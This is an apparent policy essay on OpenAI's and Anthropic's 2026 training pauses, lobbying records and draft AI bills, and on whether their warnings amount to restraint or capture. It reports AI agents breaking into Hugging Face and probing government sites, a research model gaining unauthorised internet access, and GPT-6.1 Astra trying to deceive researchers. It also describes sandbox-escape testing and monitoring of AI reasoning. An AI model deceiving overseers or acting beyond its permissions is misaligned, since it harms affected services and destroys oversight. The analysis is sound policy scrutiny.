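| First pause, July and August | The break-in at Hugging Face and early signs of Astra's hacking ability | Some training of the newest models | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | Better isolation and monitoring |
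| Astra slowdown, 7 August | A possible "Critical" rating for hacking ability | Parts of the work on Astra | Released after 27 days | Safeguards suited to that rating |
| Second pause, September | A research model's unauthorised internet access | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, 28 September | Poor results in safety tests | The release of one model | A successor came out after 50 days | Meeting OpenAI's own safety standard |

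In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and four other services during a test. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training on graded attempts at tasks) on the newest models it meant to release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

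OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not put a figure on the delays. Its new monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as whatever it monitors. Fortune (2026) reported that work on products for customers continued. Existing products stayed on sale while the pause slowed future ones.

The August announcement also came after the harm, and under political pressure. Just over a week earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that would not slow down, according to TechSpot. Other members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to Hugging Face alone.

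OpenAI's slowdown of Astra is more plausibly an act of restraint. OpenAI says the model had no part in the break-in, and no one had reported any harm from it. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability, and noted that in February Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause.

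But as Fortune pointed out, OpenAI's framework had already committed it to pausing development at that level. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks. If the law covered this promise, OpenAI may have been obeying it, and the pause would not count as restraint. The pause would still show that a written promise can influence what a company does. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by 18 August, so the next model to reach the threshold may face different rules.

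### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. A limited group of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). The released version refuses some advanced hacking tasks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said meeting the company's safety standards had taken "some extra time".

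In its safety documents, OpenAI acknowledged that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Six days after the release, the company revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI would have had little reason to write this if it had hoped to hide the risk, but customers were already getting the model.

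The delay may have hurt OpenAI's competitive position. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that OpenAI's releases had fallen behind its rivals' pace. But OpenAI mentioned in its launch announcement that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level, and within days it published new warnings about the speed of AI development. The theory that companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous predicts this timing. It explains the August slowdown less well, because OpenAI gave the same hacking ability as a reason to keep customers waiting.

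### The second pause

OpenAI announced its second pause on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI expected to have to pause again as other problems emerged.

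In October OpenAI said it had paused training because a research model had gained limited internet access in September. Before that, readers could easily have concluded that the government websites were the reason. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), so the pause had begun about five days before OpenAI announced it. If the company had wanted only good publicity, it would probably have announced the pause sooner.

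Before resuming training, OpenAI cut off internet access for the training of its most advanced models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed. It announced all this only on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) added that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

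OpenAI both set the condition for resuming training and decided when it had met that condition. On 28 September, three days before it resumed, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such training. It said it was still "building towards" full safety cases of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. The pause would have been a stronger commitment if an outside body could have kept the training stopped.

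### The model that OpenAI shelved

The same day, OpenAI said it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had also tried to deceive researchers (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

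OpenAI's delay is the clearest case of restraint among the four. The company acted before customers had used the model or been harmed by it, and no regulator had ordered the delay. But the delay came after the earlier incidents and a day before a White House meeting with AI executives. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions might also have sold badly or led to lawsuits, so the decision may have been partly ordinary quality control.

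OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If GPT-6.1 Astra would otherwise have come out in mid-October, customers waited about a month longer for an improved top model. The new model had stricter safeguards against hacking, which OpenAI said might limit some legitimate security work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). It also scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Jain had given no measurable standard in September, so outsiders could not check the new model against one. Early testers complained of unproductive loops and unfinished tasks, but OpenAI thought some of them had missed last-minute improvements.

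### Releases and spending continued

OpenAI shelved one model but released seven others between 3 September and 17 November: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Some were cheaper models for everyday work, so the number overstates how fast the most dangerous abilities were advancing.

Spending kept growing too. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing over eight years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which build much of the industry's computing capacity, planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. They had spent about $410 billion in 2025. A developer could pause a training run for safety and still need more data centres, so this growth doesn't show that the pauses were insincere. But large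 commitments make a long pause harder to afford, because the developer has to pay for the computers whether or not they are being used for training.

OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). That is plausible because its rivals did not stop too, but interruptions of two weeks and 11 days are still short.

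### Three dismissals and a lawsuit

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the researcher had communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak answered that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

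Both accounts could be partly true, because employees can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real danger. Outsiders would need the investigation's findings and the messages to judge. The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, outside evaluators may hear about fewer problems, and the next pause will be harder to check.

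On 16 November, the day before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. The lawsuit came too late to have caused the pauses, though OpenAI could have expected legal trouble from July. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had conceded in its technical report on the incident that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The admission makes the company's account more credible but may also help the state's lawyers. If a court eventually orders OpenAI to change how it tests its models, later pauses may be legally required rather than voluntary.

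By early December 2026, outsiders had been able to follow these decisions for at most five months, while the record of cigarette makers' conduct after their 1954 statements covers seven decades. DuPont took more than 13 years to act on its promise about CFCs, and BP kept its production target for 30 months before first retreating from it.

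## Lobbying records: what AI developers asked of legislators

OpenAI itself decided when each of its pauses began and ended. A law would take that decision away from the company, so a developer's response to a bill is a better test of whether it wants the limits it asks for in public. Much lobbying is private, but companies also write letters to legislators, and a complete draft bill leaked in October 2026.

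### Positions on state, federal and European laws

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Documents published by Time in June show that OpenAI had argued to European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself "high-risk" under the draft EU AI Act. Google also lobbied to shift some of the Act's duties from a model's developer to the businesses that use it.

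The final version of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, put extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice that helps developers show they comply with the Act, but Meta refused to sign.

California's SB 1047 tested how AI developers would respond to a safety rule that would cost the leading companies more than their smaller rivals, a test that may never arise according to economic theory. The 2024 bill mainly covered models that cost over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, and it would have let the state sue them. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, according to Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to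 sue before any harm had happened. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

If these companies had wanted strict rules to keep start-ups out, they would have had little reason to fight a bill that did not cover most start-ups. OpenAI's opposition is also hard to reconcile with Altman's request for licensing. The company said such rules should come from the federal government. That may have been its real view, but it was also convenient, since Congress was not close to passing any.

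Meta was more consistent because it had given few warnings. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, according to Obsolete. Meta published its models' weights and feared that SB 1047 would make it responsible for what other people did with them.

The laws that passed in 2025 were milder. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. The law requires safety frameworks and incident reports, and Anthropic said leading developers already did much of what it required. New York's RAISE Act originally had larger fines, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worried could hurt small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul brought the bill closer to California's law before signing it.

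| Law | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lobbied to soften it; signed the code | Signed the code | Lobbied to soften it; signed the code with reservations | Refused to sign the code |
| SB 1047 | Opposed | Sought changes, then leaned in favour | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead | Endorsed | Trade groups opposed | Trade groups opposed; later called it a positive step |
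| RAISE Act | Supported the final version | Criticised the first version, supported the final one | Trade group opposed | Trade group opposed |
| Federal override of state AI laws, 2025 | Asked for one | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws | Lobbied for the ban | Lobbied for the ban |

The Senate rejected the ten-year ban by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Of the four companies, Anthropic came closest to supporting in practice what it said in public, but the two laws it welcomed mostly required disclosure. In 2024 it had argued against letting a state act before a disaster, and that issue came up again in its own draft bill.

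### Company money and executives' money

Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Google's parent, Alphabet, spent well over $10 million. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. These totals cover lobbying on all subjects and don't show which bills the companies supported or opposed.

Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, raised about $125 million in 2025, including $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The Brockmans gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. Both donations came from their own money, not OpenAI's. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

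In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million of company money to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. By that month, Meta had put about $65 million of company money into committees that support candidates friendly to the AI industry in state elections.

Anthropic's donation is stronger evidence of commitment than an essay, because it made enemies of people in power, but it doesn't show which safeguards the company would accept. Brockman's donations to Leading the Future are harder to reconcile with the limits on AI that he and Altman proposed in November 2026. The group was attacking state rules before any national rule existed, so a preference for one national rule over fifty state ones doesn't fully resolve the conflict.

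### Amodei's first essay on pacing

Dario Amodei asked for a stronger law in June 2026, complaining in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves far more slowly than AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the accompanying framework would require tests of whether a model could help with hacking or biological weapons, escape control, or automate AI research.

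On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and asked the industry to slow down. Amodei gave two reasons. AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The essay set out three steps:

- Each leading developer would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees.
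- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second needs government help, partly because competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Such an agreement could be very profitable, because if all the leading developers released new models half as often, each could spend less on training without falling behind the others. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes the plan more realistic, but it also makes support for it weak evidence of willingness to lose money.

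Parekh (2026) recalls in *AI* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, did not.

### Anthropic's draft bill

By mid-October Anthropic was also sharing a draft federal bill with a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the text is 37 pages long and marked as last edited on 29 September. That edit date is 17 days after Amodei called for a slowdown.

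Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Hugging Face attack did little economic damage and hurt nobody, so the government could have acted on it only by showing that much worse harm was imminent.

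Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court in Washington to suspend a model, for an initial 45 days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the court would not have to defer to Commerce or to the outside evaluators. The draft required the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that it did not mention the harm of failing to block the model.

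Evaluators would have examined developers every 180 days. The evaluators could have certified themselves and taken payment from the developers they examined, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under Responsible Care, paying for outside audits did not measurably change how chemical companies behaved, which supports his worry.

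Anthropic's draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, has a similar provision, which in the bill's June version would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But the FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, and Hashim notes that Anthropic's draft, unlike the bill, would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on security, escaped models and automated research.

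Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said Anthropic's draft bill turned the June framework into legal language and left out some things the company wanted. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law. He also said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it.

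That explains why the draft had no waiting period, but not why it made blocking a model so difficult when the June framework had proposed giving the government power to do it. One possible reason is that Anthropic feared the government. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on military use of its models, and a company in that position would want a judge between itself and a hostile official. This motive is understandable and has little to do with burdening rivals, because the weak blocking power would have protected every developer.

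### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) listed five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include risk assessments whenever a developer starts to train a leading model or use it internally, tests by the government or licensed organisations, and embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's training as well as its release. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.

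Amodei also reversed two features of the draft. He now says that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that the government should license the organisations that test models. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another passage, in which he says that obeying the new law should not protect companies from lawsuits. This is good evidence that Anthropic's warnings are not meant to obtain a liability shield. The change on state laws is weaker evidence that he was acting on principle, because it came after the criticism in October and the Democrats' good results in the midterm elections.

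Anthropic adopted some of the plan at once. It will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research to make models more capable, and it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Parekh reports that it also stopped general releases of new leading models until its filters against misuse improve. The delay and the halt on releases count as restraint if Anthropic keeps to them, though Amodei described the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% that morning, so investors did not seem to expect the steps to cost much.

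The waiting period would slow Anthropic only slightly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if developers observed it throughout. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue.

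Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days. During the wait, researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two", and the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is about a third of one year. Both estimates rely on a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, so they are not independent of each other. Lifland works at the project, which wants a much longer slowdown.

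### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal the same day. Under it, developers would agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The two men wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

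They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. The measure is attractive because it produces a number. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. Developers could stay under the limit by focusing more on reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's abilities without improving its perplexity.

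Companies have a commercial interest in this technical argument. A limit on perplexity would most hurt developers whose strength is predicting text, and would favour those that are better at later training. OpenAI proposed a limit that would apply to itself, but the proposal had no agreed number, date or enforcer, so it did not yet require the company to give anything up.

### Who would pay

Most of these proposals would burden the leading developers more than start-ups, the opposite of what a company trying to drive out small rivals would want. The draft bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, but it also had a $500 million revenue test and placed its main duties on the largest companies. Amodei's November plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier, and OpenAI's limits would not affect developers far from them.

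If a court suspends a model that runs on Anthropic's servers, the company can switch it off, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A cautious regulator would therefore have to block an open-weight model before its release. The same rule could be much stricter for developers that publish their weights, such as Meta or Mistral, than for Anthropic.

Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Chinese companies make the cheap downloadable models that undercut American ones, so these controls are the part of the plan most likely to raise rivals' costs. Amodei says he wants them because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and many people with no stake in Anthropic agree. The controls would give Anthropic a regulatory advantage whether or not that is his main reason.

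### Capture, distraction, promotion and hypocrisy

Critics of the warnings tend to agree that the companies are up to something, but they make at least four different accusations.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks thinks the resulting rules will be too strict and hurt start-ups. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, also accuses the companies of trying to control regulation, but worries that they will govern themselves. Stoller adds that Anthropic was about to sell shares while probably losing money. The leaked draft fits Stoller's version better, because it would have made a model harder to block and left start-ups mostly alone.

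Kayser-Bril links the charge of distraction to the EU's AI Act, noting that the president of the European Commission repeated the companies' language about extinction in September 2023 and later pushed to weaken much of the Act. But the Act that passed in 2024 still covered discrimination, and it also gained duties for the most capable models. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that existential risk was drawing attention away from AI that militaries already use to kill people. The experiments on news readers found little sign of this shift, but they did not test legislators.

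The journalist Brian Merchant made a different accusation in the *Los Angeles Times* in 2023, arguing that apocalyptic talk about AI was a form of marketing. Amodei's request for a waiting period is hard to explain as marketing.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a letter saying there was a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks and asking for more government investment in defence. In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, Public Citizen accused the companies of hypocrisy, saying they were also paying lobbyists to weaken or block safeguards. That accusation doesn't require the warnings to be false or insincere. It is fair to OpenAI, Google and Meta on SB 1047, although Public Citizen does not name Meta among the letter's signers. It is less fair to Anthropic, which supported several safeguards and tried to weaken others.

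### Does independent concern answer the critics?

Besides the survey of AI researchers, Alexander points to well-known experts outside the leading companies. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for work on the methods behind modern AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers, and Bengio also turned to campaigning. LeCun is not worried and runs his own AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing might have cost him about $2 million in shares.

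Alexander's other main argument is that the leaders gave these warnings before they had companies to promote. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei was already talking publicly about an arms race that would erode safety. Altman wrote in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

These facts are evidence that the leaders are sincere, but weaker evidence about the laws their companies ask for. A founder who has feared AI since 2013 may employ lobbyists who want a bill that is easy to comply with, and may accept their advice. What a leader emphasises can also change with the company's position. According to Obsolete, Altman was playing down the risk of extinction by late 2024, when OpenAI was much richer.

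The critics make the reverse mistake when they treat a company's financial motive for warning about AI as evidence that AI is safe. Purdue was right that people could crush and abuse its old OxyContin tablets, even though it had a patent to protect when it said so.

Obsolete adds that if fear of extinction helped large technology companies, more of their leaders would spread it. In 2024 most of them dismissed it. This is evidence against a plot by the whole industry, but not against one by a few companies. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer and Meta gave its models away, so both could lose from rules that suited Anthropic and OpenAI.

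### Research on capture in AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts how companies influence AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academics. The interviews show what informed people suspect, but not how often these methods work. Public warnings best fit agenda-setting, since a company can decide which dangers legislators discuss without asking for any particular clause.

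Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, summarise Yew and Judge (2025) as arguing that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. Anthropic's draft bill, with its self-certified evaluators, is the kind of outcome Yew and Judge describe. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf also argued in 2025 that AI safety regulation is vulnerable to capture. These arguments are mainly about how capture could happen.

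Tran and colleagues looked for a kind of capture in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal requests for views about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources.

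Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of regulatory capture through public comments alone. But counting citations can't show whose comments changed a rule, and earlier research on other subjects found that businesses have more influence than most other groups. Companies may also save their best arguments for private meetings. Anthropic circulated its draft bill to a few congressional offices, so a study of public comments would have missed it.

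### Comparisons with earlier industries

Philip Morris's lobbying is the closest parallel to the leaked draft. The company, too, wanted a federal regulator on terms it could accept, and it privately fought to keep a clause that limited what others could do about its product. But Philip Morris wanted protection from lawsuits, which Amodei says AI companies should not get. It also admitted the danger of its product decades after scientists had established it, while the AI companies are warning partly about harms that have not happened.

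Like the AI companies that asked for public money to defend against cyberattacks, the nuclear vendors wanted the government to pay part of the cost of the danger. But GE and Westinghouse never asked Congress to make them build reactors more slowly. FTX supported a bill that mostly would not have applied to its main business, whereas the limits Amodei and Altman proposed in November would apply to the models their companies depend on.

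Drug makers such as Reckitt condemned an old product when they had a patented replacement ready, and DuPont could expect to sell substitutes for CFCs. Anthropic and OpenAI are warning about their newest and most valuable models and have nothing safer to sell instead. If Congress passed the limits they proposed, the two companies would have to delay their best products.
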